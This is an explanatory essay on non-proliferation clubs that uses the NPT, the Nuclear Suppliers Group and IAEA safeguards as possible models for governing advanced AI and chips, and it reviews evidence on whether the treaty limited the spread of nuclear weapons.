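# Non-proliferation clubs for critical technologies: the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model and its rivals

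## What a non-proliferation club is

A non-proliferation club is a group of states that hold or supply a dangerous technology and agree to keep it from others, or to share it only on conditions. The main precedent is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Five states have kept nuclear weapons under the treaty, and every other party promises not to acquire them. Scholars and officials now look to the NPT as a model for other technologies, chiefly advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and the chips it needs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI.

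States that fear a technology can limit what everyone may do with it or limit who may have it. Universal arms control takes the first approach, with rules that are open to all states and put the same limits on each of them, including the most powerful. Non-proliferation policy takes the second. It tries to prevent proliferation, the spread of a weapon or dangerous technology to states or groups that did not have it, and it can let the present holders keep what they have. A treaty may combine the two approaches. The NPT restricts possession but also includes a promise of disarmament, and it is the only multilateral treaty that binds the nuclear-weapon states to that goal, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*.

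Most of these technologies are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses, which makes either course harder. A plant that enriches uranium can supply a power station or a bomb. States that want to sell only for civilian use rely on export controls, national rules that require a licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. They also rely on verification, which is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply. For nuclear material this mostly means safeguards, the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts the material to weapons.

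### Clubs in economics and clubs of denial

The word "club" has an exact meaning in economics that fits non-proliferation arrangements only in part. Economists already had models for purely private goods, where one person's consumption leaves that much less for everyone else, and purely public goods, where it leaves no less for anyone else. In *An Economic Theory of Clubs*, Buchanan (1965) addressed the goods in between, such as a swimming pool. A pool may cost more than it is worth to any one household but still be worth buying for a group, although each added swimmer makes it more crowded. Buchanan therefore asked how many members the group should have.

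Buchanan's answer was to put the number of sharers, N, beside the quantity of each good in a person's utility function and in the cost that the person faces. The club has its best size, for that person, when

$u_N / u_r = f_N / f_r$

where r stands for money. The left side is what one more member is worth to an existing member, in money. It is normally negative, because of crowding. The right side is what one more member does to the existing member's costs, and it is normally negative too, because dues fall. A club should therefore grow until the harm from crowding has caught up with the saving in dues. For a purely private good that point comes at one person or one family. For a purely public good it never comes, and even a club of everybody is too small.

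Later economists put more weight on exclusion. Fraser and Hollander, in *On Membership in Clubs*, describe club goods as shared facilities that are prone to congestion and excludable, meaning the holders can in practice keep them from others. They also repeat the usual condition that a club is voluntary, since members join because they expect to gain.

A club of states that denies a technology to others also needs excludability. Its members share burdens, such as lost sales and policing their own exporters. The main benefit comes from other states going without the technology, because each one that does leaves the holders safer and helps them keep their lead. Buchanan's model has no such benefit. A swimming club keeps outsiders out so that people pay and the pool stays uncrowded, but its members gain nothing from outsiders having nowhere to swim.

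A denial club works best with few holders of the weapon and as many suppliers as can still agree with one another. Each additional holder takes away part of what the club exists to provide, although the loss shrinks as the number grows. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, point out that the tenth state to get nuclear weapons shifts the balance of power far less than the first did. Each additional supplier that agrees not to sell strengthens the club, because outsiders have one fewer place to buy. The European Leadership Network, a think tank, observed in 2023 that many states outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), an informal body of exporting states, could sell items of use in a weapons programme, but that admitting more of them would make it harder for the group to reach consensus. This limit on the number of suppliers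 is a form of the crowding Buchanan described.

A denial club also affects outsiders more than a swimming club does. It makes the technology harder to get for states that want it for civilian purposes, and it may do so without consulting them, since exporters can agree among themselves what not to sell. But outsiders can also benefit. A state without nuclear weapons is better off if its neighbours have none, whether or not it had any part in the arrangement. Both views appear in the dispute over the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) reports that the group's members present it as a provider of public goods and an enabler of peaceful nuclear trade, while developing states criticise it. Both sides are partly right, because the same refusal to sell can make a region safer while holding back civilian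 industry.

### Few members and unequal rights

The word "club" has two easily confused uses in nuclear politics. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) began with meetings of seven supplier states in London in 1975 and got the nickname "London Club". The "nuclear club" is the handful of states with nuclear weapons. Someone who complains that an arrangement is "a club" may therefore mean that it has few members or that it gives some states rights that others lack.

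UNODA counts 191 states that have joined the NPT, while Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* gives 190, or 191 with North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty divides its parties into two classes. The United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom are nuclear-weapon states, a status reserved for states that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All other states must join as non-nuclear-weapon states. This cutoff date makes the NPT a stranger club than any in Buchanan's paper, because a new member cannot enter the upper class by paying a fee or behaving well. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's fact sheet *The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (2024), India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan also have nuclear weapons but are outside the treaty.

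The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is small. Its *Participants* page lists 48 governments, and the factors for admission include an ability to supply controlled items, a working system of export controls and membership of the NPT or an equivalent treaty. Members have fairly equal rights within the group. They adopt guidelines by consensus, so Iceland can hold up a change just as China can. The guidelines are not legally binding, and each government decides on its own export licences. *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the group's description of itself as circulated by the IAEA, adds that the conditions for nuclear exports apply equally to buyers inside and outside the group. Most members are large importers and have to give the same assurances as anyone else. This is a fair answer to the charge that members trade with each other on easier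 terms, but not to the complaint that outsiders have no vote on the conditions. The group also carries over the inequality of the NPT, since its central condition, IAEA safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities, applies only to non-nuclear-weapon states.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a wide membership and places the same duties on every member. The OPCW, the organisation that carries it out, has 193 member states. No member may develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and any member that has some must destroy them (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

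| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | About 191 states | 48 governments | 193 states |
| Rights and duties | Unequal: five may hold the weapon | Equal among members; outsiders have no vote | Equal: nobody may hold the weapon |
| Legal force | Treaty | Guidelines, applied through national law | Treaty |
| Who checks | IAEA inspectors, chiefly in states without the weapon | Each government licenses its own exports | OPCW inspectors, in any member state |

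Complaints about too few members and complaints about unequal rights have different remedies. A group with too few members can admit more, though it will then act somewhat more slowly. Admitting a state does not resolve its objection to unequal rights, and nearly every state that objects to the NPT on those grounds is already a party to it. The same distinction applies to proposals for AI, because a plan that invites every country to sign may still reserve the most capable systems for two of them.

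In practice, regimes also combine these forms. The universal ban on chemical weapons, for example, works alongside a small supplier club, the Australia Group. NTI explains that the group's members coordinate their export controls on chemicals and equipment useful for such weapons. This coordination makes the ban harder to break.

### Three measures for comparing the proposals

Inclusiveness depends on both who takes part and on what terms. The NPT does well on participation but badly on terms. Wide participation also makes agreement harder where decisions need consensus. Diplomats from 130 states spent four weeks in New York in the spring of 2026 reviewing the NPT but failed to agree on a text, the third such failure in a row. According to Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), an important reason was a paragraph on Iran's nuclear programme that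 the United States insisted on keeping and Iran refused to accept.

Enforceability depends on whether anyone detects a breach and whether anyone punishes it. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process, and according to Wasil and colleagues, the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in breach of it until defectors exposed the programme. The IAEA has inspectors but cannot punish the violations they find. It reports to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force if its members agree. The IAEA also relied partly on outsiders to detect Iran's secret programme, which an exiled opposition group exposed in 2002, before inspections established the violation. A state can also weaken a treaty without breaching it, by leaving. Euronews reported in *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) that members of Iran's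 parliament were discussing leaving the NPT in November 2026.

Clubs that look similar on paper differ most in competitive advantage, meaning what members gain over outsiders and over each other. A great-power club includes rivals, as the NPT included the United States and the Soviet Union. Its members gain an advantage over outsiders, while the balance among themselves stays roughly the same. An allied club consists of friendly states and is meant at least partly to give them an advantage over a rival power. Universal rules are supposed to give nobody an advantage, but they can still affect states unequally. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the ban on biological weapons suited the major powers well, because they already had nuclear weapons and biological weapons were the option for poorer states.

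Which arrangement a state wants depends partly on whether it expects to win the technological race. Emery-Xu and colleagues borrow an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. A government that cannot tell whether it will win or lose has reason to favour limits on the race itself, because they would protect it if it lost. Once it grows confident of winning, it may want less governance, or the kind that restricts who else can enter. If that is right, support for universal rules should be strongest early, while the leaders are still unsure of their lead. But this argument is based on incentives, and governments do not always judge their own prospects well. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that President Truman insisted the Soviet Union would never build a bomb.

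### Who enforces, and at what stage

Emery-Xu and colleagues classify the ways of governing a powerful technology by who enforces the rules and when they step in. The enforcers can be bodies below the level of the state (such as professional associations), states, or an international organisation. They can step in when the technology is developed, when it spreads to new holders (proliferation), or when it is used (deployment). These options combine into nine cells, shown here with a precedent for most.

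| | Below the state | States | International body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Research norms (the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA) | Technology caps (Biological Weapons Convention) | International verification (IAEA, Chemical Weapons Convention) |
| Proliferation | Publication norms | Non-proliferation regime (NPT, Australia Group) | International monopoly (the Acheson–Lilienthal plan of 1946, which failed) |
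| Deployment | Soft law (professional standards) | National standards (OECD privacy principles) | International regulation (World Trade Organization) |

Controlling a technology at an early stage leaves more chances to catch a danger that gets past the first controls, so the people who fear a technology most tend to want control over its development. Early stages also often involve fewer actors. For example, training an AI system takes far more computing power than running one, so many more people could operate a dangerous system than could build it.

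Universal arms control, in the strong form that limits what even the leading states may develop, belongs in the top row, whether states or an international agency enforces it. Non-proliferation clubs belong in the middle cell, whether they are made up of great powers or allies, because the scheme classifies arrangements by who enforces them and when, not by whether the members are friends. The NPT is therefore in the same cell as US export controls on chip-making equipment, although the United States wrote the treaty with its chief rival and uses the controls against a rival.

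The IAEA is in the top right corner even though its best-known work is inspecting for the NPT. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is a mistake to treat the treaty and its inspectors as a single model, as people usually do, because the agency works differently for states inside the nuclear club than for those outside it. Non-nuclear-weapon states are subject to something close to international verification, with foreign inspectors in their plants, while for the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty mainly limits what other states may do.

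## How the Non-Proliferation Treaty works

### What the articles require

The first two of the treaty's eleven articles set out its unequal duties. Under Article I, in the text that UNODA publishes, each nuclear-weapon state undertakes not to transfer nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever" and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. Under Article II, each non-nuclear-weapon state undertakes not to receive such weapons, make them, or seek help in making them. Both articles also cover "other nuclear explosive devices". Some governments in the 1960s hoped to use nuclear explosions in civil engineering, and the drafters did not want anyone to acquire a bomb by claiming it was for that purpose.

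These promises leave the nuclear-weapon states a good deal of freedom. Article I does not limit how many weapons they build. It bars them from helping states without the bomb but not from helping one another, so American work with Britain on warheads could continue. It also bars them from transferring weapons, or control over them, but does not mention stationing weapons abroad, so the United States could keep bombs in West Germany as long as Americans held them. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* explains that the Americans and Soviets wrote the wording to permit both arrangements. A less familiar gap is that Article I binds only the nuclear-weapon states, and no matching clause expressly forbids a non-nuclear-weapon state from helping another country build a bomb.

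Article III partly fills that gap. It requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The nuclear-weapon states have no such duty, but no party may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for producing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards. The text does not settle whether a buyer outside the treaty has to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material or only on what it buys.

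Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as they comply with Articles I and II. The parties also undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The article does not mention enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium, or reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both have civilian and military uses, so a state can come close to having a weapon while exercising its rights.

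Article VI commits every party, with or without nuclear weapons, to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament. It sets no deadline, and its wording requires the parties to negotiate but not to reach an agreement.

Article IX limits nuclear-weapon status to states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. That includes China, which first tested in 1964, and excludes every country that built a bomb later. Changing the date would require an amendment, which under Article VIII needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the IAEA's board. Any one of the five nuclear-weapon states can therefore block the change.

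Article X lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must describe those events to the other parties and the UN Security Council, but the article does not make withdrawal depend on anyone accepting the explanation. Before the treaty opened for signature, a State Department analyst warned that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy", withdraw, and then quickly build weapons, according to declassified records in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008).

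Article X called for a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. On 11 May 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. Non-nuclear-weapon states gave up the chance to let the treaty lapse if they thought the nuclear powers were neglecting Article VI, though each can still withdraw.

### Safeguards, from declaration to the Security Council

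Each non-nuclear-weapon state must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, the model the IAEA published in 1972, gives the objective of these agreements as the "timely detection" of any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material, and deterrence through the risk of early detection. Inspectors cannot stop a government from seizing its own plutonium, but they are meant to find out soon enough for other governments to act.

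The state first declares what nuclear material it has and where, and gives the agency design information on each plant. The state also divides its plants into "material balance areas", zones in which it can measure everything that enters and leaves. The full procedures apply only once material is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched, so they do not cover ore in a mine.

The state then keeps accounts for each area and from time to time takes a physical inventory. The gap between the accounts and the inventory is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

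$MUF = (PB + X - Y) - PE$

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. The result is rarely exactly zero, even when no one has diverted material, because measurements contain errors and some material sticks in the pipes. The agency must therefore report the limits of accuracy along with the figure.

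Inspectors check the accounts with their own measurements. They count items, take samples, and use seals and cameras to learn whether anything has moved between visits. A state may object to a particular inspector, and the agency then has to propose someone else. If a state keeps refusing inspectors, the matter can go to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which is made up of some of the agency's member states.

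The board also deals with suspicions that inspectors cannot resolve. It can call on a state to take urgent action. Under the IAEA model agreement, the board may report a state to the UN Security Council if it concludes that inspectors cannot rule out a diversion and the state has had a fair chance to reassure it. The board does not have to prove that anyone is building a bomb, which matters a great deal when a state is hiding the evidence. But the Security Council's five permanent members are the same five states that may keep nuclear weapons under the treaty, and each has a veto, so a state with a friend among them may escape punishment.

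The IAEA uses the "significant quantity" to judge how much missing material is too much. It defines this as the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded", allowing for losses in manufacture. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb, if it had everything else ready.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal parts |
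|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium oxide | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

An imaginary plant makes reactor fuel from plutonium oxide. It begins the year with 60 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg, so its accounts show 80 kg. The inventory at the end of the year is 71 kg. The material unaccounted for is 9 kg, slightly more than one significant quantity. If the plant's measurements are good to within 3 kg, measurement error cannot explain the gap and the state must explain it. If they are good only to within 10 kg, the gap may be measurement error. A government could exploit that uncertainty by removing 750 g a month,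 or 9 kg over the year, which the agency calls protracted diversion.

The government might instead take the 9 kg all at once, the day after an inventory. Plutonium oxide takes one to three weeks to turn into bomb parts, so a check a year later would be far too late. Inspectors therefore also visit between inventories, and they need to come more often when the material can be converted faster. Uranium for power reactors worries them less because a state would still have to enrich it further, and because a significant quantity at 4% enrichment is nearly 1.9 tonnes of uranium, compared with about 28 kg at 90%.

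A bomb can be made with less plutonium than the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg, which people often mistake for the minimum, as Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. Moore notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg. The James Martin Center estimates that a simple device contains roughly 5 to 8 kg, so the IAEA's figure is at the top of that range. A state might in principle divert enough for a weapon while taking less than 8 kg. Moore estimates that adopting the American figure would require roughly twice as many inspections, and the agency is short of money. The IAEA's figure therefore partly reflects how much assurance governments will pay for.

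A bigger weakness was that, until the 1990s, inspectors concentrated on material and plants that states had declared. Most of their effort went to Canada, West Germany and Japan, which had large civilian nuclear industries and looked less and less likely to build a bomb. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspections ordered by the Security Council uncovered the full extent of a secret Iraqi programme to make bomb material. Iraq was a party to the NPT and had a safeguards agreement. Its accounts of declared material had been correct, but that did not prove it had declared everything.

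The IAEA could make some changes under its existing powers, such as taking environmental samples at declared sites, where traces of dust can reveal undeclared work. Others required new legal authority, which its board approved in May 1997 as the Model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts the protocol must report all its nuclear activities, including mining and waste. Inspectors can visit other locations to resolve inconsistencies, and the protocol provides for environmental sampling across the state's whole territory. The agency compares the state's reports with open sources such as commercial satellite images.

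The IAEA can conclude that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities, which it calls the "broader conclusion", only if the state has the Additional Protocol in force. States choose whether to accept the protocol. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the funder Longview Philanthropy, wrote in the magazine Asterisk that 140 had done so.

The five nuclear-weapon states let the IAEA inspect some civilian plants under "voluntary offers", which they made partly so that other countries' industries would not bear the burden alone. These arrangements are much weaker than the safeguards on other states. Nuclear Engineering International reported in *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* that the agency had found that safeguarded material in selected facilities in the five states had stayed in peaceful use "or had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided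 for in the agreements." A non-nuclear-weapon state has no comparable right to move its material into a weapons programme.

### How the two superpowers wrote it

Ireland began to press the UN on the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958. Three years later the General Assembly adopted what became known as the Irish resolution, which called for measures to stop the nuclear powers from passing on their weapons and other states from acquiring them. Many officials expected the weapons to spread anyway. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s.

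Both superpowers had reasons to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States feared that a nuclear-armed ally could drag it into a war it did not control. The Soviet Union realised after China's first test in 1964 that it might soon have several nuclear-armed neighbours. But they disagreed over the Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO fleet with American missiles and crews from several member countries. The United States saw the fleet as a way to give West Germany a share in nuclear decisions without a bomb of its own, while the Soviet Union saw it as a step towards a German bomb. Serious negotiations could not begin until the plan faded in 1965.

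That November the General Assembly called for a treaty without loopholes and with an "acceptable balance" of obligations between states with and without nuclear weapons. The official forum was an eighteen-nation committee in Geneva, co-chaired by the United States and the Soviet Union, but the two countries settled the central articles, I and II, between themselves. They began private talks in the autumn of 1966 and had agreed on the wording by early 1967, basing it on existing American law. Alberque (2017) found that the two worked closely together to make the text compatible with NATO's nuclear arrangements, which counts against later Russian claims that those arrangements break the treaty.

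On 24 August 1967 the co-chairs submitted identical drafts, which contained no language on safeguards and no article on disarmament. Comparing them with the final text gives some idea of what other states obtained over the next ten months.

American allies had the most influence on the treaty's terms, and President Johnson joked that the Germans had practically written it. Several Western European states already had inspections by Euratom, the European Communities' atomic agency, and saw no need for a second set. The Soviet Union regarded Euratom as a club of NATO members policing themselves. A compromise in early 1968 let Euratom make a joint agreement with the IAEA. West Germany and Italy also did not want to give up the nuclear option permanently while they doubted how long American protection would last. Bargaining with them produced the review conferences and the decision after 25 years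 on how long to extend the treaty.

Non-aligned states, which belonged to neither Cold War bloc, got less than they wanted. India and Mexico sought a clear list of disarmament steps, beginning with a ban on nuclear tests, but got only a reference to a test ban in the preamble and the looser promise of Article VI. According to *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018), that article arose from the fear of "being frozen indefinitely into second class status", and the superpowers backed Mexican proposals to win votes for the treaty. Non-nuclear-weapon states also secured stronger language on civilian technology.

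The General Assembly commended the text on 12 June 1968 with 95 votes in favour. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July and entered into force on 5 March 1970. India refused to sign. France and China, which had taken no part in the negotiations, joined only in 1992.

### The collusion argument

The superpowers were enemies, and each might have gained by arming its allies, so it is not obvious why they cooperated in this way. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) explains their cooperation with a theory that combines two older ones. In the first, the treaty is a grand bargain in which states willingly gave up the bomb in return for civilian technology and a promise of disarmament. In the second, it is a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else.

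Coe and Vaynman built a game-theoretic model in which neither voluntary restraint nor coercion works alone. Most states prefer a world with few nuclear powers and will forgo nuclear weapons if they expect others to do the same. A few want them anyway, so the superpowers have to coerce them. Coercion is burdensome, and the superpowers can sustain it only if most other states forgo the weapons voluntarily. The superpowers must also act together. If one restrained its allies while the other armed its own or protected a state under pressure, the first would lose out. Coe and Vaynman call the arrangement collusion because the superpowers reached it in private, sometimes disguised it, and carried it out at the expense of certain states.

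On this account, the superpowers could have promoted a treaty in the 1950s but still saw advantages in letting certain client states have nuclear weapons. They changed their minds after France became a difficult member of NATO and China quarrelled with Moscow. A bomb made an ally less obedient, so each superpower had its own reason to stop the rest of its camp from getting one. Coe and Vaynman support the theory with archival records and with data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or comply with it.

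The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes the explanation in a review for *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017). Nuti accepts that the superpowers colluded once they had settled Article I, but argues that the main reason was that each could now destroy the other. That made both want to stabilise Europe, above all by keeping the bomb from West Germany. A Soviet diplomat at the UN said at the time that the treaty was directed against West Germany and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. Nuti also points out that the Soviet Union refrained from criticising India's first test in 1974. By then West Germany had signed, and a nuclear India could be useful against China.

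Nuti's objection weakens Coe and Vaynman's account of why the collusion began more than it weakens their claim that it took place. It also suggests that enforcement was less steady than their model implies, because both superpowers could overlook a bomb when they had more pressing concerns. A shared fear of one country is a narrower basis for a treaty than a general dislike of disobedient allies, and fear of West Germany was unusually strong on both sides of the Cold War.

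### Guarantees, threats and fuel

A superpower could restrain an ally more easily when it could offer protection. A state with a security guarantee, a promise to defend it, has less need for nuclear weapons of its own. Robichaud describes this as a transaction in which states gave up their nuclear ambitions in exchange for protection from NATO or the Soviet Union. To back its promise in Western Europe, the United States stored warheads there under its own guard and trained allied forces to deliver them in a war. West German diplomats repeatedly questioned American officials to make sure the treaty would leave this system intact.

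Non-aligned states asked for something similar. They wanted the nuclear powers to promise in the treaty not to attack them with nuclear weapons and to come to their aid if someone else did. The first promise would have undercut NATO's plans, which allowed for using nuclear weapons first on the territory of the Soviet Union's non-nuclear allies. The second would have committed the United States to defend every non-nuclear party in all circumstances, including Arab states if Israel threatened them with a nuclear attack. The treaty therefore contains neither promise. Instead, the Security Council passed a resolution on 19 June 1968 stating that its nuclear-armed permanent members would have to act, under their existing UN obligations, if anyone attacked a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear weapons, but any of those members could veto such action. For India, which bordered a nuclear-armed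 China, this was a poor substitute for an alliance, and the missing guarantee was one of its reasons for not signing.

A protector could also threaten to withdraw its guarantee. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) write in *The End of Inhibition?* that the United States used its power to "persuade and coerce adversaries as well as allies" out of acquiring the bomb. South Korea and Taiwan signed the NPT in 1968 but still worked towards a bomb in the 1970s. When South Korea arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France, American officials warned that the purchase would endanger the alliance and American support for South Korea's power reactors, and South Korea cancelled it. The United States put similar pressure on Taiwan, which relied on it for arms and reactor fuel, and in 1988 got Taiwan to shut down a research reactor well suited to making plutonium. States without a protector were harder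 to threaten in this way, so the great powers relied more on sanctions and the possibility of force against them.

Control of fuel and equipment gave suppliers influence over both allies and other countries. In the 1960s the United States and Britain began to require IAEA safeguards when they sold power reactors. The most common type, the light-water reactor, runs on enriched uranium, and for years the United States was almost the only seller of this fuel outside the Soviet bloc. A buyer that broke its safeguards commitments could lose its fuel supply. Light-water reactors are also an expensive and inefficient way to make plutonium for weapons. Heavy-water reactors are much better for this purpose, and they can run on natural uranium, so their owners don't have to depend on a supplier of enriched fuel. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a heavy-water research reactor that Canada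 had supplied.

By then the suppliers' control was weakening for commercial reasons too. The 1973 oil crisis made a boom in nuclear power seem likely, and France and West Germany had entered the export market. American officials feared that sellers would offer enrichment or reprocessing plants to win reactor orders, and on some readings the treaty allowed such sales even to states that had never signed it. The main exporters responded by agreeing on a list of items they would sell only under safeguards, and by starting the London talks that became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

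## How far the treaty has held back the bomb

### The forecasts and the outcome

In February 1963 Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, gave President Kennedy a secret study naming eight states that might acquire nuclear weapons within ten years. McNamara thought many more could follow, because the cost of a bomb might fall by a factor of two to five. A month later Kennedy drew on the study when he warned publicly that there might one day be 15 to 25 nuclear states. Robichaud, in Asterisk, cites a survey of forecasts made between 1949 and 1964, which found that an overwhelming majority of forecasters thought the spread of the weapons inevitable. The number of nuclear states has risen from four to nine since Kennedy's warning.

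| State on McNamara's list | Nuclear weapons | Joined the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| China | First test in 1964 | 1992 |
| Israel | Built in secret in 1967 | Never |
| India | First test in 1974 | Never |
| South Africa | Built six, dismantled them in 1989 | 1991 |
| Sweden | None | 1970 |
| Australia | None | 1973 |
| West Germany | None | 1975 |
| Japan | None | 1976 |

McNamara's list was a much better forecast than the larger numbers. Four of the eight states built nuclear weapons, although only China and Israel did so within ten years, and the list left out Pakistan and North Korea. The table also seems to be evidence that the treaty worked. All four states that built weapons were outside it at the time, and all four that abstained joined in the 1970s.

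That pattern does not prove that the treaty worked. China and Israel had their weapons before it opened for signature in July 1968. Australia, West Germany and Japan were American allies, so American protection explains their restraint about as well as the treaty does, though Sweden had no such alliance. The forecasters may also have misjudged what governments wanted. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet "resisted the temptation" to make atomic weapons once it was physically able to, but he was generalising from three great powers. If most other governments never much wanted the bomb, there might have been about nine nuclear states even without the treaty.

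### States that sign because they do not want the bomb

Comparing members of the treaty with non-members does not settle how far it has held back the bomb, because governments choose whether to join. Members could pursue the bomb less often than non-members even if the treaty changed no one's behaviour. For example, if ten states out of 100 want the bomb, the other 90 might all sign because they give up nothing by doing so. If four of the ten sign and cheat while six stay out, only 4 of the 94 members, about 4%, pursue a bomb, compared with all six non-members.

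Scholars who doubt the treaty's influence regard it as a result of restraint rather than a cause, and add that it has no means of enforcement when a state believes its survival is at stake. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, sets these doubts against two ways the treaty might change behaviour. Inspections make it more likely that other governments will discover cheating. The treaty also gives some people within a country a stake in compliance, such as the operators of nuclear power plants, who do not want a weapons programme to disrupt their business.

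Researchers cannot rely on governments to say why they joined, because every government has reason to claim it has no interest in the bomb. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that some members never wanted the bomb, some wanted it but signed under pressure, and some later came under leaders who regretted signing. The treaty restrains only the last two groups. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

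Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address the problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). Each observation in their data covered one country in one year. They matched observations of treaty members with observations of non-members that were very similar on a number of variables, including the estimated probability of ratifying the treaty. From a regression on the matched sample, they estimated that the probability of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

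Matching can only correct for what researchers can measure. In the example of the 100 states, it would help if the ten that wanted the bomb shared visible traits, such as a hostile neighbour, but not if their wish for a bomb showed up only in secret files. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge this limit. They tested how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to reverse their finding, and found that it would have to be quite strong. A weaker one could still have inflated the estimate, so the test supports the direction of the effect more than its size.

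The data are also thin. Few states have ever built a bomb, and historians disagree about when some secret programmes began and ended, so reclassifying a handful of cases can change a result. CSIS nevertheless calls Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate the most credible statistical answer so far, but warns that there may never be a firm one because nobody can assign states to the treaty at random. Kaplow's *Signing Away the Bomb: The Surprising Success of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2022) also takes the favourable view.

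### Sanctions, allies and politics at home

Other things changed while the treaty was gaining members. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) gives much of the credit to the United States, where Congress passed laws in the late 1970s that made the threat of sanctions credible. Since then, Miller argues, sanctions have failed to halt programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting. This success is hard to see because of another selection effect. States that give up the idea for fear of sanctions never suffer them, so sanctions fall mostly on states that had decided to accept them.

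Nearly a dozen states began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have done so since, according to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile of the researcher. That timing fits both sanctions and the treaty as explanations, so differences between states are better evidence. *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (Miller, 2014), a doctoral thesis, found that states dependent on the United States had been less likely to pursue the bomb since the sanctions laws came in, and that deterrence by sanctions largely accounted for the decline in proliferation over time. Case studies of Pakistan and Taiwan suggested that the threat of sanctions can stop even an existing programme if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. In a roundtable on Miller's later book, published by the security studies forum ISSF, Julia MacDonald called the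 argument about sanctions "convincing and supported by a significant body of evidence."

The treaty still has a role in Miller's explanation, because inspections help a government that threatens sanctions find out who is cheating. The treaty also gives other countries a reason to join the sanctions, since the target has broken a promise it made to them as well. But if Miller is right, the treaty depends heavily on a dominant power willing to punish its own friends, and it does much less to restrain states that need nothing from that power.

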